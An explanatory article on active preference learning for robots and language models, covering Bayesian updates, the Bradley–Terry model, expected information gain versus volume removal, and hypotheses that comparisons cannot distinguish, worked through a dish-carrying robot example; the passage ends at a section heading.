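# Active preference queries when the answers cannot tell hypotheses apart

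## Learning what someone wants by asking for comparisons

Active preference learning is a family of methods for inferring what a person wants from her choices. A program shows her two or more options, she picks the one she likes better, and the program uses her pick to narrow down what she might want. "Active" means that the program also chooses each question based on her earlier answers. Engineers use these methods to adapt robots to particular owners, to train language models, and to help chat assistants check what a user meant before doing the work.

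Instead of comparing options, a person can convey a goal by writing it as code, demonstrating the task, or scoring each attempt. Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2023) explain in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning and Optimization* that these methods often work badly with robots, because an arm with many joints is hard to steer by hand and people struggle to attach a number to a motion. Demonstrations can mislead even when steering is easy. Research on autonomous driving found that people generally preferred a car that drove more timidly than they do. A comparison only requires the person to watch two motions and choose one.

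However, each answer carries little information. A choice between two options gives at most one bit, the same as a fair coin toss, and learners that represent a person's preferences with a neural network typically need tens of thousands of choices. No one teaching a household robot will answer that many questions. So it matters a lot which questions the machine asks, and whether it can detect when more questions would be pointless.

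### Reward functions and hypotheses

A reward function gives every possible behaviour a number, which is higher the more the person would like that behaviour. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) starts with the example of a household robot that collects plates from a kitchen table. Owners differ on how far the robot should stay from obstacles and how fast it should move, so the manufacturer cannot settle the reward function in advance.

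The reward is usually a weighted sum of measurable features of a motion, such as its speed and its clearance from obstacles. The designer chooses the features, and the program is given them and has to learn the weights. Suppose motion X has speed 3 and clearance 1 on some scale, and motion Y has speed 1 and clearance 3. An owner with weight 2 on speed and weight 1 on clearance gives X a reward of 7 and Y a reward of 5. If her weights were swapped, X would get 5 and Y would get 7. Asking her which motion she prefers is therefore a way to learn about her weights without mentioning them.

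Each full setting of the weights is a hypothesis about what the person wants. It defines a candidate reward function, which assigns a reward to every behaviour that the features can describe, including behaviour in situations that nobody has shown her or asked her about.

### The loop

Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh (2021), in *APReL*, describe a software library built around a cycle that much of the robotics work shares. It runs like this:

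1. Give each hypothesis a probability before any answer has come in. These starting probabilities are the prior. They may all be equal, or they may come from earlier demonstrations.
2. Put a query to the person: two or more options, of which she is to pick one. The options come from the question set, meaning all the queries the learner is able to put. A common rule takes the query with the highest expected information gain, the amount by which an answer should shrink the uncertainty on average.
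3. Record her pick.
4. Revise the probability of every hypothesis by Bayes' rule. The revised probabilities are the posterior.
5. Treat the posterior as the new prior and go back to step 2, or stop and act on what the answers have taught so far.

Bayes' rule itself is short. For each hypothesis, multiply its current probability by the probability that a person who fits this hypothesis would have given the answer just recorded. The products no longer add up to 1, so divide each of them by their total:

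P(hypothesis | answer) = P(hypothesis) × P(answer | hypothesis) ÷ (the same product, summed over all hypotheses)

Real weights vary continuously, so there are infinitely many hypotheses. Programs therefore draw a large random sample of weight settings, in proportion to their probability, and compute with the sample.

The repeated multiplication is valid only if her answers are independent of each other once the hypothesis is fixed. They are not independent if she misjudges the same pair of clips in the same way every time. The program then counts one mistake as several pieces of evidence and becomes overconfident.

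### How probable is each answer?

Bayes' rule needs a number for P(answer | hypothesis), and people are not perfectly consistent, so the number is rarely 0 or 1. An answer model supplies it. The most common choice goes back to a 1952 article on paired comparisons by the statisticians Bradley and Terry. Write R(A) and R(B) for the rewards that a hypothesis gives to options A and B. The Bradley–Terry model then sets

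P(she picks A) = exp(R(A)) ÷ (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B))))

When the rewards are equal, she picks A half the time. A reward gap of 1 in A's favour raises that to 73%, a gap of 2.2 to 90%, and a gap of 5 to more than 99%. The closer the rewards, the more often she picks the worse option.

The formula depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Adding 10 to the reward of every behaviour leaves the probability of every answer unchanged, so no number of comparisons could reveal the extra 10. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) make this point about reward models in general in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey written for statisticians, where they explain that pairwise data identify only reward differences. Failing to detect the extra 10 does no harm, because the same behaviour ranks highest with or without it, but failing to detect other differences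 between hypotheses can.

Some researchers multiply the gap by a number representing how reliably a person answers. At zero, she picks at random, and as the number grows, her picks track her rewards more closely. Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues use the probit model, which replaces the formula above with the bell curve's cumulative distribution and behaves similarly. Every version is a guess about human psychology, and a poor guess makes the posterior less accurate. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues name this dependence as the main limitation of their method.

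### Where such querying is in use

The robot studies are small and use concrete tasks. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), a robot arm carries a mug of coffee past a person and a laptop. The user's earlier demonstrations leave one feature uncertain, such as how far to stay from the person, and the robot asks the user to compare pairs of motions that differ in that feature. Twelve participants answered ten queries for each of two tasks. *CRED* (2026) reports a user study on tabletop and navigation tasks with only six queries per task, in which the motions were drawn as arrows over a picture of the scene. In *Improving through Interaction* (Dennler, 2026), participants taught a robot arm how to hand over objects and a social robot how to express its state in gestures.

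Language models are the larger application. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, annotators compare two responses to the same prompt. Developers fit a reward model (a network that scores responses) to these comparisons, usually with the Bradley–Terry formula, and then train the language model further to produce high-scoring responses. Much of this data comes from a fixed batch of comparisons, so earlier answers don't influence which comparisons come later. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) instead repeats a cycle of predicting the quality of candidate responses and the uncertainty of each prediction, selecting a pair, getting a preference and retraining. Its datasets matched or beat those built by fixed rules with as little as one-sixth of the annotated data. A large language model stood in for the human annotators, so this result is evidence about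 the selection of pairs but little evidence about how people would cope with the selected questions.

Researchers disagree about which pairs are most worth comparing. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) favours near-ties because they are the most ambiguous. Melikidze and colleagues introduce two methods that instead choose pairs with a large predicted difference in quality.

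Chat assistants ask their questions in words. OpenAI tells users that ChatGPT may ask clarifying questions before it begins a long piece of research, and Anthropic documents a tool that lets Claude present a question with a list of options. In one scenario from *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a user wants a smart lock within a week but doesn't say whether she would rather install it herself or have someone do it. Asking her which she prefers is functionally a preference query that compares two descriptions instead of two film clips.

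An assistant can ask such questions without keeping explicit probabilities, but two research systems do keep them. *BALAR* (2026) has a language model list the ways a request is unclear and a few possible values for each, then assign priors, draft candidate questions and fill in a table of how likely each answer would be. *Value of Information* (2026) restricts the assistant to closed questions and has the language model predict how a user with each possible intent would reply. Both systems rely on a language model's estimates of how users will answer, which is convenient but adds another possible source of error.

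### A robot that carries dishes

Suppose a robot carries dishes from the kitchen to the dining table. It doesn't know whether its owner wants it to go fast or slow, or whether she minds if it passes close to a sleeping child. There are therefore four hypotheses, one for each combination. Since the robot has no evidence about which is true, it gives each a prior probability of 1/4.

Entropy, a measure due to Claude Shannon, expresses how uncertain the robot is. Multiply each probability by its base-2 logarithm, add up the products and reverse the sign:

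H = −Σ p × log₂ p

Entropy is measured in bits. Two equally likely possibilities have an entropy of 1 bit, four have 2 bits, a 90:10 split has 0.47 bits, and certainty has 0. The robot therefore starts with 2 bits of uncertainty, one about speed and one about the child. Entropy doesn't account for stakes, so a bit about dish-carrying speed counts as much as a bit about the child, although the owner surely cares more about the child.

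The robot asks its questions using a library of video clips of itself at work. The clips differ in speed, and all were filmed with no child in the room. When the robot shows the owner a fast clip next to a slow one, her answer matches her true preference 90% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of about 2.2 under the Bradley–Terry model.

She picks the fast clip. The update goes as follows.

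| Hypothesis | Prior | Chance of picking the fast clip | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants fast, minds passing the child | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.225 | 0.45 |
| Wants fast, does not mind | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.225 | 0.45 |
| Wants slow, minds passing the child | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.05 |
| Wants slow, does not mind | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.05 |

The products add up to 0.5, and dividing each by 0.5 gives the last column. The probability that she wants speed rises from 50% to 90%, and the entropy drops from 2 bits to 1.47.

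If she picks the fast clip again in a second query of the same kind, the probability of "fast" rises to 98.8% and the entropy falls to about 1.10 bits. If she picks the slow clip, the two answers cancel, all four hypotheses go back to a probability of 0.25, and the entropy rises to 2 bits. A single answer can therefore leave the robot more uncertain than before, although answers reduce uncertainty on average.

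The two hypotheses in which she minds about the child have a combined posterior probability of 0.45 + 0.05 = 0.5, the same as at the start. Because no clip includes a child, each of these hypotheses predicts the same answers as the one that differs only in that she doesn't mind, so Bayes' rule can't separate them. After a hundred more answers, the robot would be almost certain about speed but still at 50:50 about the child. The owner could settle the question in one sentence, but the robot has no clip that would let it ask her.

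A question set can easily have this kind of gap for good reasons, such as safety. Merker and colleagues rendered their queries in simulation because running arbitrary motions on a real arm is unsafe. They note that a safety filter causes another problem, because the robot then shows only acceptable behaviour, and reward models fitted to such data overrate the behaviour that people reject. The dish robot's exact problem can also occur in their method. When the robot tells the user to attend only to the features in doubt, a pair of motions that agree on those features yields no information.

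Nothing looks wrong to the owner. The robot shows her two clips, she answers honestly, and the learner updates and is ready to ask again. How would the learner detect that another answer cannot help, and what should it do then?

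## Picking the question with the highest expected information gain

The dish robot cannot know how its owner will answer a question, but it can work out beforehand what each possible answer would do to its beliefs. It runs Bayes' rule once for every answer she might give, computes the entropy that each answer would leave, and averages those entropies in proportion to how likely the answers are. The expected information gain of a question Q, also called mutual information, is the entropy now minus that average:

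gain(Q) = H(hypothesis) − Σ P(answer) × H(hypothesis | answer)

The sum runs over the possible answers. For the first choice, between a fast clip and a slow one, the entropy is 2 bits before the person answers and would be 1.469 bits after either answer, so the gain is 0.531 bits. The robot calculates this gain for every pair of clips in its library and shows the pair with the highest gain.

David MacKay wrote about information-based rules for selecting data in 1992, and Houlsby and colleagues applied the idea to preference learning in 2011. Bıyık and colleagues later argued in *Asking Easy Questions* for using expected information gain to choose questions that compare robot motions, at a time when a different rule was popular for this task.

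### The robot's uncertainty minus the person's

The same number comes out of a calculation that looks quite different. Bayes' rule, rearranged, reads

P(hypothesis | answer) ÷ P(hypothesis) = P(answer | hypothesis) ÷ P(answer)

If an answer makes a hypothesis 1.8 times as probable as before, then that hypothesis made the answer 1.8 times as probable as the robot had expected. The gain is the average logarithm of this ratio, and one can compute the average from either side of the equation. The left side leads to the definition above. The right side leads to

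gain(Q) = H(answer) − Σ P(hypothesis) × H(answer | hypothesis)

H(answer) is the robot's uncertainty about which clip she will pick. The sum after the minus sign is the uncertainty that would remain even if the robot knew exactly what she wanted, because her answers are inconsistent. Bıyık and colleagues call this the human's uncertainty. In the opening question, the robot gives each clip a 50% chance, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. If it knew she wanted speed, it would still expect her to pick the slow clip one time in ten, which is 0.469 bits. The difference is 0.531 bits, as before.

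A question scores well when the robot can't predict the owner's answer but she would find it easy to give, whatever she wants. Easy questions need no separate bonus because the score already subtracts the noise in the answers, which lowers the score of hard questions. However, the program calculates her uncertainty from the answer model rather than measuring it, so if a pair of clips is confusing for some reason other than a small reward gap, the program will still classify the question as easy.

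### Estimating the gain from a sample

Working with answers is also more practical, because a pairwise question has only two of them. Bıyık and colleagues derive an estimate that needs nothing except the answer model and a sample of M weight settings:

gain(Q) ≈ (1/M) × Σ Σ P(answer | h) × log₂( M × P(answer | h) ÷ Σ P(answer | h′) )

The double sum covers every answer and every sampled hypothesis h, and the sum inside the logarithm covers the whole sample again. In steps:

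1. Draw M weight settings from the posterior.
2. For each setting, use the answer model to compute the probability of each answer.
3. For each answer, average these probabilities over the sample. The average is the robot's forecast of that answer.
4. Divide each hypothesis's probability for the answer by the forecast, and take the base-2 logarithm. The result is positive if the hypothesis makes the answer likelier than the forecast does, negative if it makes it less likely, and 0 if the two agree.
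5. Multiply each logarithm by the hypothesis's probability for that answer, add everything up, and divide by M.

The dish robot's four hypotheses start out equally probable, so we can treat them as a sample with M = 4. The probability of the answer "fast" is 0.9 under two of them and 0.1 under the other two, so the forecast is 0.5. The ratios of these probabilities to the forecast are 1.8, 1.8, 0.2 and 0.2, and their base-2 logarithms are 0.848, 0.848, −2.322 and −2.322. Multiplying each logarithm by its probability gives 0.763, 0.763, −0.232 and −0.232, which add up to 1.062. By symmetry, the answer "slow" adds another 1.062. Dividing the total of 2.124 by 4 gives an expected information gain of 0.531 bits.

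A program repeats this for each candidate question. In their experiments, Bıyık and colleagues used samples of 100 weight settings and searched 500,000 randomly generated pairs of motions. With only 100 settings, the estimated gain of a particular question can be wrong.

### What another speed question is worth

The gain depends on what the robot already believes, so the same question loses value as consistent answers come in.

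| Belief that she wants speed | Forecast that she picks the fast clip | Robot's uncertainty (bits) | Her uncertainty (bits) | Gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, before any answer | 50% | 1.000 | 0.469 | 0.531 |
| 90%, after one "fast" | 82% | 0.680 | 0.469 | 0.211 |
| 98.8%, after two | 89% | 0.499 | 0.469 | 0.030 |

The 82% in the middle row is the sum of 0.9 × 0.9, the chance that she wants speed and answers "fast", and 0.1 × 0.1, the chance that she wants slowness but answers "fast" by mistake. The original definition gives the same gain for this row. A second "fast" would leave 1.095 bits of uncertainty, and a "slow" would leave 2 bits. Weighted by 82% and 18%, these average 1.258 bits, which is 0.211 below the current 1.469.

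Her uncertainty is the same in every row, since two fast answers don't make her more consistent. The robot's uncertainty about her does shrink, and once it is almost as low as her own noise, another answer adds almost no information. The gain counts every bit equally, including bits about parameters that could never change what the robot does.

Since the value of a question depends on current beliefs, it makes sense to use any available evidence before choosing questions. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, where a demonstration of the task sets the prior and comparisons refine it. In a simulated driving task, one demonstration and 10 comparisons gave as accurate a reward function as 30 comparisons alone. Matching that combination without a demonstration took 35 comparisons for landing a spacecraft and 20 for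 reaching with a robot arm. These results used volume removal, the older selection rule. With information gain, using the demonstration before the questions was consistently but only slightly better than adding it afterwards.

### Why an unpredictable answer is not enough

A simpler rule would be to ask whichever question has the least predictable answer, using the table's column for the robot's uncertainty and ignoring the one for hers. This rule would overvalue the speed question. The robot's uncertainty about her answer can't fall below 0.469 bits as the "fast" answers accumulate, because she will always make occasional mistakes. Even after a hundred consistent answers, the question would still score almost half a bit.

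Volume removal, which Sadigh and colleagues applied to robot preferences in 2017, has this weakness. In the robot's first update, the four products of prior and answer probability added up to 0.5 before the robot rescaled them into a posterior. Volume removal skips the rescaling and treats the missing 0.5 as the share of the hypothesis space the answer eliminated. It then picks the question that eliminates the most on average.

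The products always add up to the forecast probability of the answer, so an answer with probability P(answer) removes 1 − P(answer). Averaging over the answers gives

removed(Q) = Σ P(answer) × (1 − P(answer)) = 1 − Σ P(answer)²

The individual hypotheses have dropped out of this formula. All that matters is how evenly the robot's forecast is spread over the answers.

Bıyık and colleagues prove that the best possible question under this rule is to show the same motion twice. The proof has two steps. Take a question with K options. The K forecast probabilities add up to 1, so their squares add up to at least 1/K, with equality when all the answers are equally probable. No question can therefore remove more than 1 − 1/K, or 0.5 for a pair. Now make all K options identical. Every hypothesis gives them the same reward, the answer model gives each a probability of 1/K, and the question removes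 exactly 1 − 1/K. Nothing can beat it, although the answer carries no information at all. (The published proof squares each hypothesis's probabilities first and then averages them, whereas the objective that the program computes averages first. The upper bound is the same either way.)

This question has an expected information gain of 0, the lowest possible score, since information gain is never negative. Each hypothesis gives each of the K answers a probability of 1/K, so the forecast is also 1/K. The ratio of the two is therefore always 1, and its logarithm is 0.

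For the dish robot, the fast-slow pair and a pair of identical clips each remove 0.5 of the volume at first. After the owner picks the fast clip once, the fast-slow pair removes 1 − 0.82² − 0.18² = 0.295, while the identical clips still remove 0.5. A robot that used volume removal would then show her the same clip twice instead of the fast-slow pair, which still has an expected information gain of 0.211 bits.

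Researchers had nevertheless got good results from volume removal. Bıyık and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of finding the pair of motions that scores best on the volume removal objective. Search programs often get stuck at a local optimum, and these local optima tend to be more informative than the global optimum.

#### A coin flip and a decisive question

Identical clips are an extreme case, but volume removal also goes wrong with clips that differ. Suppose the owner is equally likely to pick either clip in question A under every hypothesis. In question B, she almost certainly picks the left clip under half of the hypotheses and the right clip under the other half. The robot's forecast is 50:50 for both questions, so they tie on answer entropy (1 bit) and on volume removed (0.5). Information gain subtracts the owner's own uncertainty from the answer entropy. Her uncertainty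 is 1 bit for question A and about 0 for question B, so the information gain is 0 for A and about 1 bit for B.

Real questions lie between these two. If a question splits the hypotheses in half and she answers it correctly 55% of the time, it yields 0.007 bits. At 75% it yields 0.19 bits, at 90% 0.531, and at 99% about 0.92, but volume removal gives all four questions the same score.

Bıyık and colleagues illustrate the problem with a robot that reaches for plates and must learn what speed its user prefers, between 0 and 10 metres per second. With volume removal, the robot may try to halve that range by asking whether she prefers 4.9 or 5.1. If she likes whichever speed is closer to her ideal, a choice between 2 and 8 would divide the hypotheses at the same midpoint, and she could tell the two clips apart.

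For language models, *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* recommends comparing near-ties. A pair can be a near-tie in the learner's forecast because each hypothesis rates the options about equally, or because some hypotheses strongly favor one option and others strongly favor the other. Only the second kind of near-tie has high expected information gain.

### Tests in 2019

Bıyık and colleagues compared information gain with volume removal on four simulated tasks: an abstract system governed by linear equations, a car on a highway, a machine that tosses an object into baskets, and a Fetch robot arm that reaches past obstacles. They created 100 simulated users with random preferences. After each answer, they measured how closely the sampled weights matched the direction of the user's true weights. Learning was faster with information gain on all four tasks.

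They also ran every test with a third answer, "about equal". This helped volume removal. Users shown two identical clips choose "about equal" more often than either other answer, so the three answers are not equally likely and identical clips are no longer the optimal query. Learning was still faster with information gain, which also led to fewer mistaken answers than volume removal, especially in the early questions. It led to only slightly fewer than randomly chosen pairs did, presumably because two random motions usually differ enough for a user to tell which she likes better.

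These simulations favoured the method in that the simulated users chose answers using the same formula the learner assumed. The results therefore don't show how well information gain works when the learner's model of how users answer is wrong.

The studies with people partly fill that gap. Fifteen participants used the driving and tossing simulators, and 12 watched a real Fetch robot. To encourage consistent answers, the researchers first had participants rank the features of the task, which were described in plain language. Each participant then answered 30 questions in random order, 15 from each method, without knowing which method had produced each one.

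After each question, participants rated on a seven-point scale how easy it was to choose, and said whether they could tell the two options apart. They rated the information-gain questions easier in all three settings (p < 0.005). Volume removal produced several pairs that they could not tell apart. The difference between the methods in how often participants could tell the options apart was statistically significant on both simulators, but the paper doesn't claim significance for the real robot.

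At the end, participants in the simulator tasks saw two motions, each optimised for the weights learned by one of the methods, and rated which better matched their preferences. They favoured the information-gain motion on both tasks (p < 0.05). The Fetch study did not include this comparison because computing the optimal arm motions would have taken too long.

The ratings are good evidence that people, and not just simulated users, found the pairs chosen by volume removal hard. They are weaker evidence for information gain itself, because the studies with people compared it only with volume removal, which has a known defect, and not with randomly chosen questions. The sample was small, and participants who have just ranked the features may answer more consistently than an owner who has never thought about them.

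### Use in 2026

Zhou and Biyik (2026) still use this criterion, with the same formula and sample estimate, in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, and describe information gain as the state of the art for reward functions with few parameters. They extend it to neural networks, which have so many weights that sampling plausible settings takes a lot of computation. They restrict the sampling to a small set of directions in which the weights can vary, and update the probabilities with an extended Kalman filter, a standard tool for tracking a changing estimate. They report that, on benchmarks of simulated control tasks, their method needed no more answers than other Bayesian methods for neural networks and ran much faster.

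For neural networks, the most common rule is ensemble disagreement. Developers train several reward models and ask about the pair on which the models' predicted winners vary most. Unlike volume removal, this rule compares hypotheses. But if it counts only which option each model predicts will win, it ignores the size of the gap between the options' scores. Disagreement is then greatest when the models split evenly, even if each has only a slight preference, so the learner can again end up asking about options scored 4.9 and 5.1.

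### One question at a time

All these rules are called greedy, myopic or one-step because they judge each question as if it were the last. Ideally the robot would plan a whole tree of questions, with a different follow-up for each answer, but finding the best tree is NP-hard in general, so no known method does it efficiently for large problems. It therefore matters how much information the robot loses by being greedy.

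In their 2019 paper, Bıyık and colleagues claimed that greedy selection gathers at least a share 1 − ε of the information in the best sequence of questions if it may ask ln(1/ε) times as many. The claim assumes that the robot chooses from a finite set of questions and makes no sampling errors. Greedy selection would then get at least 63% of the information with the same number of questions, and at least 95% with three times as many.

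This guarantee depends on submodularity, a precise form of diminishing returns in which a question adds less information the more questions are already in the set. Information gain has this property on average if the answers are independent once the hypothesis is fixed. For example, three speed questions planned in advance add 0.531, 0.211 and 0.120 bits in turn.

But an active learner picks each question after seeing the previous answers, so the guarantee needs a stronger condition, adaptive submodularity, which requires that the expected value of a question must never rise, whatever the answers have been. The dish robot example violates this condition. After one "fast" answer, another speed question is worth 0.211 bits. If she then picks the slow clip, the two answers cancel and the value of the next speed question rises back to 0.531 bits.

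Bıyık and colleagues corrected the claim themselves in the 2020 article, stating that information gain has no such guarantee because it is not adaptive submodular. Bıyık (2022) repeats this in the dissertation *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*. Myers, Bıyık and colleagues (2021) explain in *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings* that the guarantee holds only if the learner selects all its questions before it sees any answers. They add that in contrived cases greedy selection can do far worse than the best adaptive sequence. The answer to a question may reveal little by itself but show which question to ask next, and greedy selection does not account for that benefit.

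Volume removal has a guarantee for adaptive questioning, but the guarantee concerns the volume removed, not what the robot learns. A robot could satisfy it perfectly while learning nothing, by repeatedly asking its owner to compare a clip with itself. Myers and colleagues therefore use information gain, which lacks a guarantee but, they say, works far better in practice.

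## What happens when all remaining hypotheses predict the same answer

After two "fast" answers in a row, the dish robot has 1.095 bits of uncertainty left. One of those bits is about whether its owner minds the robot passing the child. No clip in its library can reveal that, so planning several questions ahead would hardly help.

Two hypotheses are answer-equivalent relative to a question set if they give exactly the same probability to every answer to every question in the set. If a person picks the faster of two clips 90% of the time under one hypothesis and 60% of the time under another, both hypotheses make the faster clip the more likely choice, but repeating the question enough times would distinguish them.

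Answer-equivalence sorts each hypothesis into exactly one class. The dish robot has two classes, one containing the two hypotheses in which she wants speed and the other containing the two in which she wants slowness. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, call such a sorting an invariance partition. Some engineers accept that comparisons can identify only the class. *UBP2* (2026), which presents a method for learning robot behaviour from preferences, treats the learned reward as a substitute from the same class as the true reward, which it does not claim to recover.

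### The odds stay where the prior put them

Take two answer-equivalent hypotheses, h₁ and h₂, and divide Bayes' rule for one by Bayes' rule for the other. The total that rescales the probabilities is the same for both, so it cancels:

P(h₁ | answer) ÷ P(h₂ | answer) = [P(h₁) ÷ P(h₂)] × [P(answer | h₁) ÷ P(answer | h₂)]

The last bracket is 1 because the two hypotheses give the answer the same probability, so the answer leaves the odds unchanged. This holds for every question in the set, so the odds stay the same however many questions the owner answers and however cleverly the robot chooses them. A more careful owner wouldn't help either, because her mistakes aren't what keeps the odds from changing.

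Suppose that all the hypotheses with any probability left are in one class. The robot's forecast of each answer then matches what every one of them predicts, so every question in the set has an information gain of 0. The gain was also 0 for a clip compared with itself, but in that case the robot could switch to a better question.

### Splitting the entropy

The robot's entropy is the sum of two terms, its uncertainty about which class is true and its average uncertainty within a class:

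H(hypothesis) = H(class) + Σ P(class) × H(hypothesis | class)

| | Which class (bits) | Within the class (bits) | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any answer | 1.000 | 1.000 | 2.000 |
| After one "fast" | 0.469 | 1.000 | 1.469 |
| After two | 0.095 | 1.000 | 1.095 |
| After three | 0.015 | 1.000 | 1.015 |

Questions from the set can be expected to reduce only the class term. The other term is the residual uncertainty, which for this robot is the bit about the child. The class term therefore limits the expected gain from further questions. After two "fast" answers, the robot can expect to gain at most 0.095 bits in total from all the questions in the library, however often it repeats them.

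The robot's overall belief about the child can change even though the odds within a class never do. Suppose the manufacturer believes that 80% of owners who want a slow robot mind about the child, but only 40% of those who want a fast one do. If the robot initially considers the two speed preferences equally likely, it starts out 60% confident that its owner minds. After one "fast" answer, it is 90% confident that she wants a fast robot, and the probability that she minds falls to 0.9 × 40% + 0.1 × 80% = 44%.

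The robot seems to have learned something about the child from clips with no child in them. In fact the odds within each class are unchanged, at 2:3 among the fast hypotheses and 4:1 among the slow ones. All that has changed is how much weight each class gets. More "fast" answers would bring the probability closer and closer to 40%, which is simply the manufacturer's own figure. *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis* (2021) states the general rule: given the part of a model that data can identify, the posterior for the rest equals its prior. (The two classes now have different internal entropies, 0.97 and 0.72 bits, so a single answer can shift the within-class term. Its expected value still doesn't change.)

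When all remaining hypotheses predict the same answer, a program will not raise an error. As long as the prior probabilities add up to 1, the posterior is well defined and the program can sample from it. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) credits work by Lindley in 1971 and Poirier in 1998 with the point that one can analyse such a model but learn nothing from the data about some of its parameters. Sampling can make it look as if the program is learning. If the true probability that the owner minds is 50% and the program draws a fresh sample of 100 weight settings after each answer, the share of settings in which the owner minds will usually vary between 40% and 60% by chance.

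### What comparisons of behaviour leave open

The dish robot's clips lack a child because of how they were filmed. Other gaps come from the mathematics of comparison and might remain even in a much bigger library. Skalse and colleagues catalogued these gaps. They attach a reward to each transition, a step from one situation to the next. They assume the person compares the total rewards of two behaviours and makes mistakes according to the Bradley–Terry model. They also assume unlimited data, so any remaining uncertainty comes from answer-equivalence.

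If the person compares complete behaviours that each begin from one of the usual starting points, the person's answers cannot reveal two kinds of change to the reward function. The first is any change to the reward for transitions that no such behaviour can reach. The dish robot has this problem because, in a room with no child, nothing it does can bring it close to one.

The other is potential shaping, which assigns every situation a number called its potential. For each transition, it adds the potential of the situation the robot enters and subtracts the potential of the one it leaves. Suppose the hallway has a potential of 5 and the kitchen and dining room have 0. The robot gains 5 for stepping into the hallway and loses 5 for stepping out, so any trip from the kitchen to the dining room has the same total as before. (This ignores discounting, which needs a small correction to the formula.)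 If all starting points share the same nonzero potential, every total shifts by the same amount, and the shift cancels in comparisons.

A clip that ended in the hallway would reveal the 5 points. More generally, Skalse and colleagues prove that if the person can compare arbitrary fragments of behaviour, the answers determine the reward of every possible transition. This result has limited practical use because it requires very flexible questions, including comparisons between a single step and an empty clip, and depends on people making mistakes exactly as modelled.

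A person who never makes mistakes reveals less about her preferences than one who sometimes does. Under the Bradley–Terry model, how often she picks the worse clip depends on how far apart the two clips' rewards are, so the robot can estimate that difference from her mistakes. If she always picks the better clip, her answers would stay the same even if every reward were doubled, so the robot learns the order of the clips but not how far apart their rewards are.

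### When the ambiguity is harmless

Equivalent hypotheses cause no trouble if the learner would do the same thing under all of them. Skalse and colleagues test for this by checking whether any two reward functions that produce the same data also produce the same result in the application. Potential shaping passes if the application is finding the best behaviour, because Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that it never changes which behaviour is best. Doubling all the rewards passes too. Most of the data sources in the catalogue pass as long as the robot acts in the environment where it learned. The notable exception is comparisons without mistakes, which can fail when actions have random outcomes.

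The reward assigned to an unreachable transition doesn't matter until that transition becomes reachable. If the dish robot always worked in a house with no children, it wouldn't matter what reward it assigned to passing a child. When it moves to a house with a sleeping child, the two hypotheses within each class recommend different routes. Skalse and colleagues point out that there can be no guarantees if a learner can reach very different situations in deployment than it could in training. What it has "learned" about the new situations depends mostly on its algorithm's built-in tendencies.

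Whether the remaining ambiguity matters can also depend on the decision. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, let people answer that two behaviours are incomparable, for example because one is faster and the other safer. With two objectives, and setting aside an unknown scale, the answers leave open which learned score belongs to which objective. With three or more, infinitely many sets of scores can fit equally well. The sum of the scores is the same in all of them, so a robot that weighs the objectives equally will behave correctly, but one that has to put safety first can't tell which score measures safety.

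### Three cases in which the best behaviour stays unknown

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) describes three situations in which unlimited comparisons can fail to reveal the best behaviour. All three arise under the usual assumption that people judge a clip by the sum of its rewards.

#### A person who makes no mistakes

Suppose a safe action is worth 0, while a gamble is equally likely to win some amount or lose 10. If a win is worth 11, the gamble is worth 0.5 on average and the robot should take it. If a win is worth 9, the gamble is worth −0.5 and the robot should not. A person who compares the outcomes without error ranks winning above safety and safety above losing in both cases, so the robot can't learn from her answers whether to gamble.

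In principle, the robot could tell the two hypotheses apart by how often she makes mistakes. With rewards on this scale, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that she will wrongly choose safety over a win about once in 60,000 answers if a win is worth 11, and about once in 8,000 if it is worth 9. No robot will collect enough answers to detect that difference.

#### A constant added to every step

Adding 10 to the reward of every complete behaviour is harmless, as the first section explained, but adding a constant to every *step* can change which behaviour has the higher total reward, because longer behaviours receive more of it.

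Suppose the dish robot is deciding between two hypotheses about its owner. Under hypothesis A, the robot loses 1 point per step until the dishes are on the table. Hypothesis B adds 2 points to every step, so the robot gains 1 point per step instead. Every clip is 10 steps long. Smoothness and other features add 3 points to clip X and 1 point to clip Y.

| | Clip X | Clip Y | Difference | Chance that she picks X |
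|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: −1 per step | −10 + 3 = −7 | −10 + 1 = −9 | 2 | 88% |
| B: +1 per step | 10 + 3 = 13 | 10 + 1 = 11 | 2 | 88% |

Both clips get 20 extra points (2 × 10), which cancel. This happens for any pair of equally long clips, so the two hypotheses are answer-equivalent relative to the library.

Now the robot has to deliver the dishes, either by a direct route of 20 steps or by a detour of 40. Ignoring smoothness, the direct route scores −20 under A and the detour scores −40, so the robot should go straight to the table. Under B they score +20 and +40, so the detour is better, and never arriving would be better still. Knox and colleagues give the same example for a small grid world, where changing the reward per step from −1 to +1 makes the best policy avoid the goal.

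The shift matters only because the robot can influence how long the task takes. If the task always took 100 steps, B would add 200 points to every behaviour and the ranking would stay the same. Knox and colleagues suspect this is partly why researchers so often force tasks to have a fixed length. In their grid-world experiments, where episodes could end early, learning under the usual assumption did catastrophically badly unless they added a stopgap, with both synthetic and human preferences.

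This holds when the clips have equal lengths, as Knox and colleagues assume. Skalse and colleagues reach the seemingly contradictory conclusion that comparisons of fragments determine the reward of every possible transition, including any constant, because they allow clips of unequal lengths. If the dish robot's owner could compare the complete 20-step and 40-step deliveries, A would predict that she picks the short one and B that she picks the long one, each with near certainty.

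#### Clips that last one step

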